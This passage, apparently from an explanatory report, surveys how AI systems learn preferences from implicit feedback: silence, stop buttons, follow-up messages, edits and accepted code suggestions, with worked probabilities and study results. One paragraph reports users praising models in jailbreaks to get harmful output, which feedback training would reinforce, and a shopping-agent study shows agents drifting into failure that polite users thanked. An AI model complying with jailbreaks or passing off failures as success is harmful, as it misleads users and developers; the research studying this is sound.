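| Chance of silence after a bad action | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Probability that the action was acceptable, given silence | 0.97 | 0.83 |
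| Probability that the action was acceptable, given a stop | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A stop lowers the probability that the action was acceptable to 0.18 in both cases. Only a watching user can stop an action, so inattention reduces both stopping rates by the same factor, and a stop remains 18 times as likely after a bad action as after an acceptable one. Inattention therefore weakens endorsement far more than veto, although it makes vetoes rarer, at about 4 per 100 actions instead of 22. The calculation assumes that the user's attention doesn't depend on the quality of the action. If she is more likely to notice bad changes, the probability after silence is higher than 0.83.

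A system that ignores whether the user is paying attention can get her preferences backwards. In Jeon and colleagues' model, someone who prefers stopping to continuing will stop more than half the time, for any positive β. The inattentive user stops only 18% of bad actions. An assistant that applied this model without allowing for inattention would conclude that she prefers the bad actions to go ahead.

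Repeated silence is stronger evidence of approval than a single silence only if the user's lapses of attention are independent. Suppose the assistant makes the same kind of change ten times and she never objects. If she had a separate 20% chance of watching each time, the probability that she finds this kind of change acceptable rises to 0.96. If instead there was a 20% chance that she watched the whole session and an 80% chance that she watched none of it, the probability is only 0.82. That is slightly less than after a single silence, because a watching user has about a 40% chance of objecting at least once in ten changes even if she finds that kind of change acceptable. An assistant that treated each silence as a new endorsement would then become more confident than the evidence justifies.

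### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

People also leave evidence of their preferences before an AI system arrives. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that Alice has told to go to a purple door. She forgot to mention the vase in its path. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

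Reward Learning by Simulating the Past starts from the present state s₀ and a candidate reward function. It considers the ways Alice could have acted over the previous T steps if she had that reward function, and adds up the probabilities of all histories that end in s₀. It then adjusts the reward function to make s₀ as likely as possible. The robot combines the inferred reward function with its explicit instruction.

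Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and it also learned preferences that called for action. When it found two apples in a basket near some trees, it went on picking apples without being told to. In another world, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and put in the remaining battery. Two rival methods penalise a robot for changing its surroundings. They failed in the train world when the instruction didn't mention the train, because they counted using the battery as an unwanted change.

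The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Similarly, a calendar without Friday morning meetings suggests a preference only if someone has proposed a meeting at that time, and silence after an assistant's action suggests approval only if the user had the opportunity to object.

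What the algorithm learned also depended on how long it assumed Alice had been active. When it assumed a much longer time than the true one, it still learned what to leave alone, but not that she wanted apples, because someone who collects two apples in 100 steps apparently doesn't want them much. Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, including that the robot already knows how the world works and which features of it might matter. They also question whether a robot should take on tasks it has inferred, since it might pursue those instead of the task it was given.

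### When silence does not mean approval

For some people, silence normally means disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual agent with rewards and punishments. Across 227 training sessions, they observed the following strategies:

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Sessions |
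|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

If a reward-focused trainer is silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, her silence lowers a 0.80 probability that an action is correct to 0.31. A rule that counts moving on as approval, like the one in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, would wrongly count her silence as approval. Loftin and colleagues' algorithms can estimate a trainer's strategy during training, and they learned from less feedback than algorithms that treat rewards and punishments as numbers to maximise. Their trainers had agreed to teach and could give praise, though, whereas someone with only a stop button can't be reward-focused.

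Silence becomes harder to interpret as users tire. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that trainers can give less feedback as a session goes on and more when the learner makes mistakes. If designers assume that users object at a constant rate, their system will treat a tired user's silence as growing satisfaction.

Politeness has a similar effect. If the attentive user in the earlier calculation holds back half of the stops she would otherwise make, her silence raises the probability to 0.88 instead of 0.97. People are more likely to let a small annoyance pass than a serious mistake, so her silence would probably still be fairly good evidence that nothing terrible had happened. If she doesn't know she can object, she will be silent whatever the assistant does, and the probability stays at 0.80.

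These problems are less severe in some settings. *Bsmooth* (2016) describes a search system that asks which meaning of an ambiguous term a person intends and offers one meaning as the default. Workers might have accepted the default out of laziness, so the researchers compared how often workers accepted it for each term with how often they chose the same meaning in a version that collected explicit feedback. The rates were similar, even when the default was bad. Accepting a default was informative here, presumably because the workers were looking at the question when they accepted it.

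### Wrong models of the person

A low β represents random error, but many human errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person walking through a grid who takes a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a distant one. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better. Across the paper's simulated environments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. A robot that knew how a person erred could sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one.

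People also judge performance against their expectations. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether trainers praise or punish a decision depends partly on the learner's current behavior. A user may thank the system for a clumsy draft in the first week but complain about a similar one in the third. If the system scores both reactions on the same scale, it will wrongly infer that the user's taste has changed.

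No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort what is inferred about her preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a small bias in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if the bias is of the worst possible kind. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and supports this with simulated and human data. Better models of people should therefore help in ordinary cases, although the worst case rules out a general guarantee. Jeon and colleagues accept that with a bad enough model, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

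### Which action caused the reaction?

A veto is weaker evidence about each action when it covers a batch of them, although inattention doesn't weaken it. Suppose the assistant moves the supplier's meeting, declines a lunch and emails a colleague, and the user sees all three actions together and presses stop. Working out which of them she objected to is a credit assignment problem. A stop after one action lowered the probability that it was acceptable from 0.80 to 0.18. If she stops 90% of batches containing at least one bad action and 5% of the rest, and the actions are independent, a stop after three actions lowers the probability for each one only to 0.61. In a batch of ten it falls only to 0.78, so the stop gives almost no information about any particular action.

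Spencer and colleagues deal with this by blaming a fixed 15 steps of driving. They chose that length because the car's controller plans 15 steps ahead, and a car that ends up in a bad state has usually been heading there for about that long. This works for a car because it hits the wall soon after it steers wrongly, but a badly worded email may not cause trouble for a week, by which time the assistant has done hundreds of other things. Jeon and colleagues suggest, hypothetically, that the person could pick out the best segment of what the robot did. An assistant could similarly ask its user to pick out the worst. A separate undo button for each action would provide much the same information without a question, if the user were willing to go through the list.

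Users also face a credit assignment problem. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that when a robot learns from corrections in batches, the user may not be able to tell which correction changed its behaviour. If the robot updates after each correction, the user can see how it interpreted that correction and fix a misunderstanding before it affects more of the robot's behaviour.

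### Modelling attention and asking

An assistant can try to find out whether the user was watching. Her silence justifies raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.97 if the assistant knows she was, but the probability should stay at 0.80 if it knows she wasn't. An open window or a notification she has tapped is some evidence of attention. But people can look at a screen without noticing what has changed on it, and in Pu and colleagues' study, programmers ignored or failed to notice about a third of the assistant's unprompted actions.

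The assistant can also ask the user when it is uncertain. Jeon and colleagues show how to choose the kind of feedback expected to reduce uncertainty the most, taking the user's time into account. In their simulations, asking for demonstrations worked best early on, when the robot had little information, and asking for comparisons between two behaviours worked best later.

Whether an assistant should ask about a change depends on how long a mistake would take to repair. Suppose a bad calendar change takes ten minutes to repair if nobody catches it now, and answering a question takes the user one minute. If the user watches 20% of the time and says nothing, there is a 17% chance that the change was bad. The expected repair time is 1.7 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If it wrongly assumes that the user is always watching, it estimates a 3% chance and an expected repair time of about 15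 seconds, so it skips a question it should have asked.

A designer could catch this error by having the assistant ask about a small random sample of the changes the user said nothing about, including those it was confident about. The answers would show that about 17% of these changes were bad, not 3%. However, about five in six of the questions would interrupt the user about a change she had no objection to.

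## Can language models learn from users' follow-up messages?

Unlike an undo click, a follow-up message can explain why the user was dissatisfied, and the assistant doesn't have to interrupt anyone to ask. Users write enormous numbers of these messages. Training on them has improved language models on several tests, often by only a few percentage points, but it has also made some models worse. The results depend a lot on whether the training data separates real complaints from ordinary conversation, and on how the model is trained to respond to a complaint.

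### What the logs contain

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs, so it is closer to everyday use. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, about a third of them from WildChat, using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme, which covers praise and the four kinds of critical message in the calendar example.

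More than half of the later messages contained feedback, including 30 of the 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of the 74 in LMSYS. Praise was rare, presumably because satisfied users tend to leave or ask about something else. The feedback categories are hard to apply consistently. When two researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact category was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

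Labelling millions of messages by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do it. In the fully labelled conversations, the model found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. The misses may not matter much when logs are so plentiful, but the false alarms matter more because they add complaints to the training data that users never made.

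A different problem with praise is that the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate ones that it could have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safety training, in which users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. A developer who reinforced every praised answer would also reinforce the answers in these jailbreaks. In WildChat, however, the praised requests were of higher quality than the rest, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to difficult questions. The meaning of praise therefore depends partly on who uses the service, and even sincere users may praise a model for flattering them.

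Complaints look more reliable, and they don't seem to be mostly protests against refusals. Models refused fewer than 3% of requests in each collection, and the rate was similar whether users went on to praise, complain or do neither.

### Training on what users complained about

The simplest approach is to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Liu and colleagues tried this with KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, usually improved, but Vicuna-7B, another small open model, barely changed on one benchmark and got worse on the other.

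They then tested whether it helps to use what the complaint says. GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the models in the logs, wrote a new version of each criticised answer. In one condition it saw only the original request. In the other it also saw the first answer and the user's complaint. The researchers trained Vicuna and Mistral to imitate the new answers, and for comparison they also trained them on new versions of randomly chosen answers. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions written by people to cover common kinds of request, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both. These are the results for training on WildChat:

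| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

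Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback. Using the user's complaint helped both Mistral and Vicuna on MT-Bench but hurt both on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench may be too hard for this kind of training to help. They also suggest that because WildBench's requests are detailed and clear, a model trained to guess users' unstated preferences may follow their instructions less closely. For example, if one user complains that a summary left out the dates, training on a summary with dates may teach the model to add dates that the next user didn't ask for.

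### Learning by hindsight

Training a model to imitate a rewritten answer doesn't show which part of the first answer was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model scores its original answer a second time, after seeing the user's reply, so no rewrite is needed.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. While writing, the model gives each token yᵢ a probability π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), based on the conversation and the tokens already written. To get the hindsight probability, the software adds o to the prompt, describes it as a future user message that should guide the answer, and runs the same model over the same tokens. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of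 the ratio between the two probabilities:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic.

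| Token | Probability at first | Probability in hindsight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | log(0.80 / 0.70) ≈ +0.13 |
| comma | 0.60 | 0.04 | log(0.04 / 0.60) ≈ −2.71 |

The update makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, lowering the comma's probability makes other continuations more likely, especially stopping after "YES". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part. These updates move the model's ordinary predictions towards its hindsight predictions, averaged over the answers it might give, so the researchers call the method self-distillation.

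The method also doesn't require anyone to decide which messages are feedback. If the user's reply has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities should be about the same and the model should learn almost nothing. In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then for 27 × 4, and the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. When the user instead asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative advantages. Occasionally a change of subject slightly reinforced the previous answer, so moving on can count as weak endorsement.

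Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a proof that their method serves the user's unknown reward function r. They assume that users tend to choose the reply with the highest reward, much as Jeon and colleagues do, and that the model's hindsight probabilities follow Bayes' rule, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · p(o | x, y). Under these assumptions, the average advantage of a whole answer is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where Z is a normalising term.

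The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and the proof gives little support to the method in practice, so the case for it has to come from experiments. Z depends on the answer, so a higher advantage doesn't always mean a higher reward. If one answer makes every possible reply better by the same amount, both terms rise equally and the advantage stays the same. The second assumption also conflicts with the water example. Users are most likely to say "I said YES or NO only" after an answer that breaks the rule, so by Bayes' rule the complaint should make the rambling answer more probable. Instead it becomes less probable, presumably because the model is prompted to use the complaint as guidance.

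### What hindsight training achieved

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. These contained about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, the answer and the user's next message. The table shows scores before and after training for two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

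| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Mathematics and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | Creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

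Two models from another family, Olmo 3, improved by less than two points on every benchmark. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a model can already interpret users' replies well. That could explain why the 4B model got worse at hard prompts, but not why it improved most on AlpacaEval.

### Criticised answers as bad examples

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints mainly to find answers the model should avoid. In WildFeedback, users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in only 5%, so bad examples are easier to find than good ones. DRIFT pairs each criticised answer with a new answer to the same request from the model being trained. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the new answer relative to the criticised one without a separate reward model. The updated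 model writes the new answers for the next round. Nobody checks that each new answer is better than the criticised one, so the method relies on this being true often enough.

After two rounds, a 7B model from the older Qwen2.5 family improved its WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. A 14B model's score rose from 55.1 to 58.4 after one round and stayed about the same after the second. The models trained with DRIFT also passed tests that checked whether training had made them easier to jailbreak or more toxic.

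It is less clear how much of this improvement came from users. DRIFT normally shows the model the user's complaint when generating the preferred answer, but leaving it out made little difference. Wang and colleagues also trained the models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than users scored the answers. The 7B model reached 50.9 on WildBench and the 14B model 59.3, slightly higher than with real complaints. DRIFT may therefore work mostly by teaching a model to prefer its own current answers to weaker ones, regardless of who identified the weaker ones.

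### Corrections for everyone, preferences for some

A shared model should learn a factual correction for everyone, but not one user's taste for cooking analogies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate the two. Their system, SLIFT, uses the model itself to split each follow-up message into parts and sort them into three types:

- **Fix:** something that every fully valid answer to the original request needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had set.
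- **Spec:** an optional refinement that fits the request, such as an analogy with a kitchen.
- **Null:** anything that gives no reliable lesson about the answer, such as a request for an unrelated poem.

A part of the feedback is a Fix if every fully valid answer to the original request satisfies it, and a Spec if only some do. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations, it labelled 19.4% of the parts Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. If these labels are right, fewer than a fifth of the parts were suitable for changing how the model behaves towards everyone.

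SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the model. The first learns from Fixes, using a version of the hindsight method, and changes the default answer. The second learns from Specs and, given the request and the default answer, either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. After training on real feedback, a 14B Ministral 3 model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. When the same add-on was used for both Fixes and Specs, each score was about two points lower.

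Li and colleagues also trained the second add-on only on cases where the answer needed changing. The IFEval score fell to 57.6, below the original model's 65.9, apparently because the add-on hadn't learned when to leave an answer alone and changed ones that already followed the instructions.

This study also tested Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, hindsight training, on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Hindsight training raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered the Ministral model's from 49.8 to 48.7. SLIFT raised the same models' scores to 55.9 and 53.2. Li and colleagues were comparing their own system with a rival, though, so the difference needs independent confirmation.

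*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which includes work from Meta, describes another way to separate general lessons from personal ones. One version of its method revises unsatisfactory answers based on users' replies, as Liu and colleagues did. The other trains with a reward model that considers what past conversations show about a user, so the same answer can earn different rewards for different users. Both versions, trained on conversations from WildChat, beat strong alternatives at personalisation and following instructions. Revised answers worked better here than in Liu and colleagues' study, possibly because the Meta method optimises preferences between answers, whereas Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate the revisions.

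### Adapting to one person

Tests of a model's continuing adaptation to one person have mostly used simulated people. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, and Qwen3-4B learned from this user's replies. A judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its behaviour. In a longer experiment, another model learned three compatible preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones.

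These conditions were very favourable. The researchers told the simulated user to comment only on its stated preferences, so almost every reply was relevant feedback. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was also the judge, and it had the same description of the user's preferences and was told to ignore factual accuracy. Real people mostly write about their task, and the model has to pick out their preferences from everything else they say. The experiments show that the method can learn a clear preference that the user keeps repeating.

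*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) personalises a model without retraining it. It records the model's internal activity as a vector, or long list of numbers, while the model writes its first answer in a conversation (h₀) and again while it writes its answer after the user's feedback (h₁). It averages the difference h₁ − h₀ over all of a user's conversations to get a direction v, then adds a multiple of v to the model's internal activity when that user asks something new. Averaging should roughly cancel out changes due to the topic but preserve consistent ones, such as a shift towards brevity if the user keeps asking for shorter answers.

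Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations each. A language model that saw each user's profile judged responses in pairs, and the researchers used its judgments to calculate Elo ratings. On new topics, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364 to 1605, a gain of 241 points. The researchers also tried other users' directions on five of the simulated users. A user's own direction beat the others by only about 32 to 72 points. These ratings may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain came from changes most of the simulated users liked. A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on the situation, such as short answers at work and long ones at home.

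### When users thank an agent that has failed

When a model learns continually, its mistakes can compound, because a bad lesson today affects the behaviour it learns from tomorrow. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, acting as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and was trained each night on the attempts judged successful. When the shop's true score determined success, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, with the user's comments in view, its test score peaked at about 52 on day 6 and had fallen to 5 after a year.

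Kongsilp then used a separate model, fixed throughout, to judge each attempt from the user's request and reaction alone. With simulated users who reacted somewhat like real people, three out of five runs collapsed after the first night. The assistants in those runs had mostly learned to stop buying things. In each of those runs, the judge had accepted between one and three failed attempts because the user had been polite about them. It gave the top score to one attempt in which the assistant had bought nothing and the user said, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

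A new version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored thanks for effort. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached using the true score. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single misclassified give-up. The other four declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although their lessons still contained few failures. Kongsilp links this decline to the small number of lessons. A stricter judge keeps out more failures but also gives the model fewer lessons.

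Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers himself, and the guide used to train the new judge contained an example almost identical to the message quoted above, so the 1.0% error rate is probably lower than it would be with real users. The models are also far smaller than those behind most chatbots, and larger ones may be more robust.

A better judge can't solve the problem of users not knowing whether the assistant succeeded. In a second experiment, which simulated customer service, customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the agent had actually changed their booking. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. A calendar user may likewise thank an assistant without knowing that it failed to move a meeting.

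### Why the results differ

Some studies select their data much more carefully than others. WildFeedback contains only about 3% of WildChat's conversations. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on an equally large random sample of WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, compared with 51.9 after training on WildFeedback. Its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4, below the untrained model's 14.0. Simulated feedback is cleaner still. The SLIFT study used a language model to identify feedback that was relevant, specific, actionable and clear about what was wrong. The model found such feedback in 97.0% of MemoryBench's simulated tasks but only 50.4% of tasks from real conversations, or 54.0% when the types of task were matched. Methods that succeed with simulated users will therefore probably learn more slowly from real ones.

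The results also depend on which model wrote the logged answers. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The source of the answers may also explain why SPIN, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with DRIFT, lowered the 7B model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9. SPIN treats logged answers that satisfied users as better than the new model's own. DRIFT trains the model away from logged answers, so it benefits when they come from older models.

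Old logs also provide weaker feedback, because users were complaining about another model's mistakes. The hindsight method is designed for on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that logged conversations bias it. A company could avoid this by training on recent conversations with its own model.

Finally, the measured gains depend on the benchmark and how it is scored. DRIFT raised the 7B model's AlpacaEval score by 9.0 points, but by only 3.0 after a standard correction for answer length, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Liu and colleagues' use of complaints helped on one of two benchmarks, MT-Bench and WildBench, but not on the other. In most of these tests another language model chose the better answer, and researchers working from public logs can't ask the people who complained whether the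 retrained model suits them better. A company that trains on accepted code or edits can at least check whether its users keep more of what the new model writes.

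## What happens when a model is trained on what users keep, edit and reject?

An edit gives a developer a version the user was willing to use, which few complaints do. Suppose the calendar assistant drafts an email to the supplier, and the user rewrites the second sentence before sending it. The developer now has both texts and could train the model to imitate the edited one. But the edited email isn't necessarily worth copying, because the user may have fixed the one sentence that annoyed her and left three dull ones alone.

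### Better than the draft, not ideal

Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in 2012, avoids this problem by assuming only that the edited text is better than the draft, not that it is good. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. Let x be the request, y the model's draft, ȳ the edited version and R\* the user's unknown reward function. The method assumes that R\*(x, ȳ) > R\*(x, y), so each edit yields a preference pair in which ȳ, the user's version, is preferred to y. Raters' comparisons also yield preference pairs, but the model usually writes both texts, so a good answer can appear only if the model happens to produce one.

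The method comes with a guarantee, which depends on how much the edits improve the drafts. If y\* is the best possible text, feedback is α-informative with slack ξ when

R\*(x, ȳ) − R\*(x, y) ≥ α · [R\*(x, y\*) − R\*(x, y)] − ξ

Suppose a draft is worth 4 to the user, the best possible email is worth 10, and her edited version is worth 7. She has closed half the gap, so the condition holds with α = 0.5 and no slack. If she accidentally made the email worse, bringing it down to 3, the condition would hold only with a slack of 4. Tucker and colleagues prove that

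average regret ≤ (average slack + average ranking loss) / α

Regret is how far the model's drafts fall short of the best possible text. Ranking loss is the reward lost when the model scores its drafts above better versions. The model offers the draft it scores highest, so whenever the user improves on it, the model has made a ranking error exactly as large as her improvement. Her improvement is at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible text, minus any slack. The gap is therefore at most the sum of the ranking error and the slack, divided by α.

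If ranking errors shrink with training, the drafts therefore approach the best possible text, apart from any error the slack adds. Small edits loosen the bound but don't push the model in the wrong direction. Two of the conditions are hard to meet in practice. A language model can't search all possible texts for the one it ranks highest, and nobody has proved that a large model's ranking errors shrink at a known rate, as those of simple linear models do.

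CoRLL, the algorithm that Tucker and colleagues built on this result, samples one or more drafts, offers the user the one it scores highest, and trains with DPO on that draft paired with the user's edit. Collecting edits from people would have been too expensive, so an "expert" model stood in for the user. It supplied a text only slightly better than the draft in one condition and rewrote just the last few tokens in another. A 7B model learned to write better summaries even when the expert rewrote only five tokens. With slightly better texts as feedback, GPT-4 judged the trained model's summaries better than the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% after training on ordinary comparisons. For a 13B general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%.

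CoRLL also tolerated many wrong labels. In a noisier version, the expert returned its best attempt even when that was worse than the draft. By late in training, over 35% of the summary pairs and over 45% of the assistant pairs labeled the worse text as better, yet the win rates barely changed. But because these were the expert's best attempts, many were probably only slightly worse than the draft and added little slack. A person who keeps deleting a correct warning because it looks fussy adds much more slack each time, and her errors all push the model in the same direction.

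### Inferring why the user made an edit

A preference pair shows which text is better but not why. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that tries to put the reason into words. It prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains an edit, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with a numerical summary of the task. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the prompt.

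If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description of the user's preferences it used for that draft, because a language model asked to explain a missing edit would wrongly infer that the user had no preference. The method requires no retraining, and the user can read and correct what it has inferred. This partly answers the objection that learned tendencies are hidden from the people they describe.

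GPT-4 acted as both assistant and user in the main experiments. The simulated user wanted a different style for each type of document, such as children's storytelling for news articles. Across 200 tasks, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that was told the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Two simpler methods that learned a single preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35%, which shows that applying a preference from one situation to another can do harm. The evidence from people is limited to three participants, who edited outputs to fit a preference the researchers gave them rather than one of their own.

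Later work has used CIPHER as a starting point. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) compares it with a method that infers preferences from samples of a user's own writing. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues returned to retraining in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) and asked which part of an edit to learn from. A developer can treat the edited text as an example to imitate, the original and edited texts as a preference pair, or the amount of editing as a penalty.

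They tested the first two on Llama 3.1 8B, again with simulated users. A "strong" user corrected everything she disliked, while a "weak" user corrected only some of it each time. The table shows how much a strong user then had to edit, as a fraction of each response's length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, edits from strong user | Summaries, edits from weak user | Emails, edits from strong user | Emails, edits from weak user |
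|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the edits were thorough, since a half-corrected summary is a poor example. Training on preference pairs should depend less on how thorough the edits are, and for emails it did. But for summaries edited by the strong user, training on pairs alone left more to edit than no training. Combining the two methods was by far the best choice for summaries, but hardly helped with emails when the edits were partial. Misra and colleagues suggest keeping several trained models and gradually favouring whichever one users edit least. They leave a study with people to future work.

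The amount of editing is also a crude measure of how bad a draft was. A user who corrects "we can deliver on Friday" to "we cannot deliver on Friday" changes one word, while turning three paragraphs into bullet points changes dozens. Training a model to minimise editing would therefore penalise the layout more than the false promise.

### Cursor Tab and learning when to show nothing

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained models on the reactions of real users at very large scale. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The performance figures below for its Tab and Composer models come from the company itself.

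Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change as she types and may display it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes nobody could guess the next change, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

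Jain gives a simplified set of rewards: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%.

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing the suggestion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
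| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 40% | +0.15 | Show it |
| 60% | +0.35 | Show it |

In general, if the reward for an accepted suggestion is a and the penalty for a rejected one is b, the threshold is b / (a + b), so the developer sets it by choosing a and b. Here one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, which is in effect an estimate of how much interruption programmers will tolerate. Jain says the real reward is more complicated and depends partly on the size of the suggestion.

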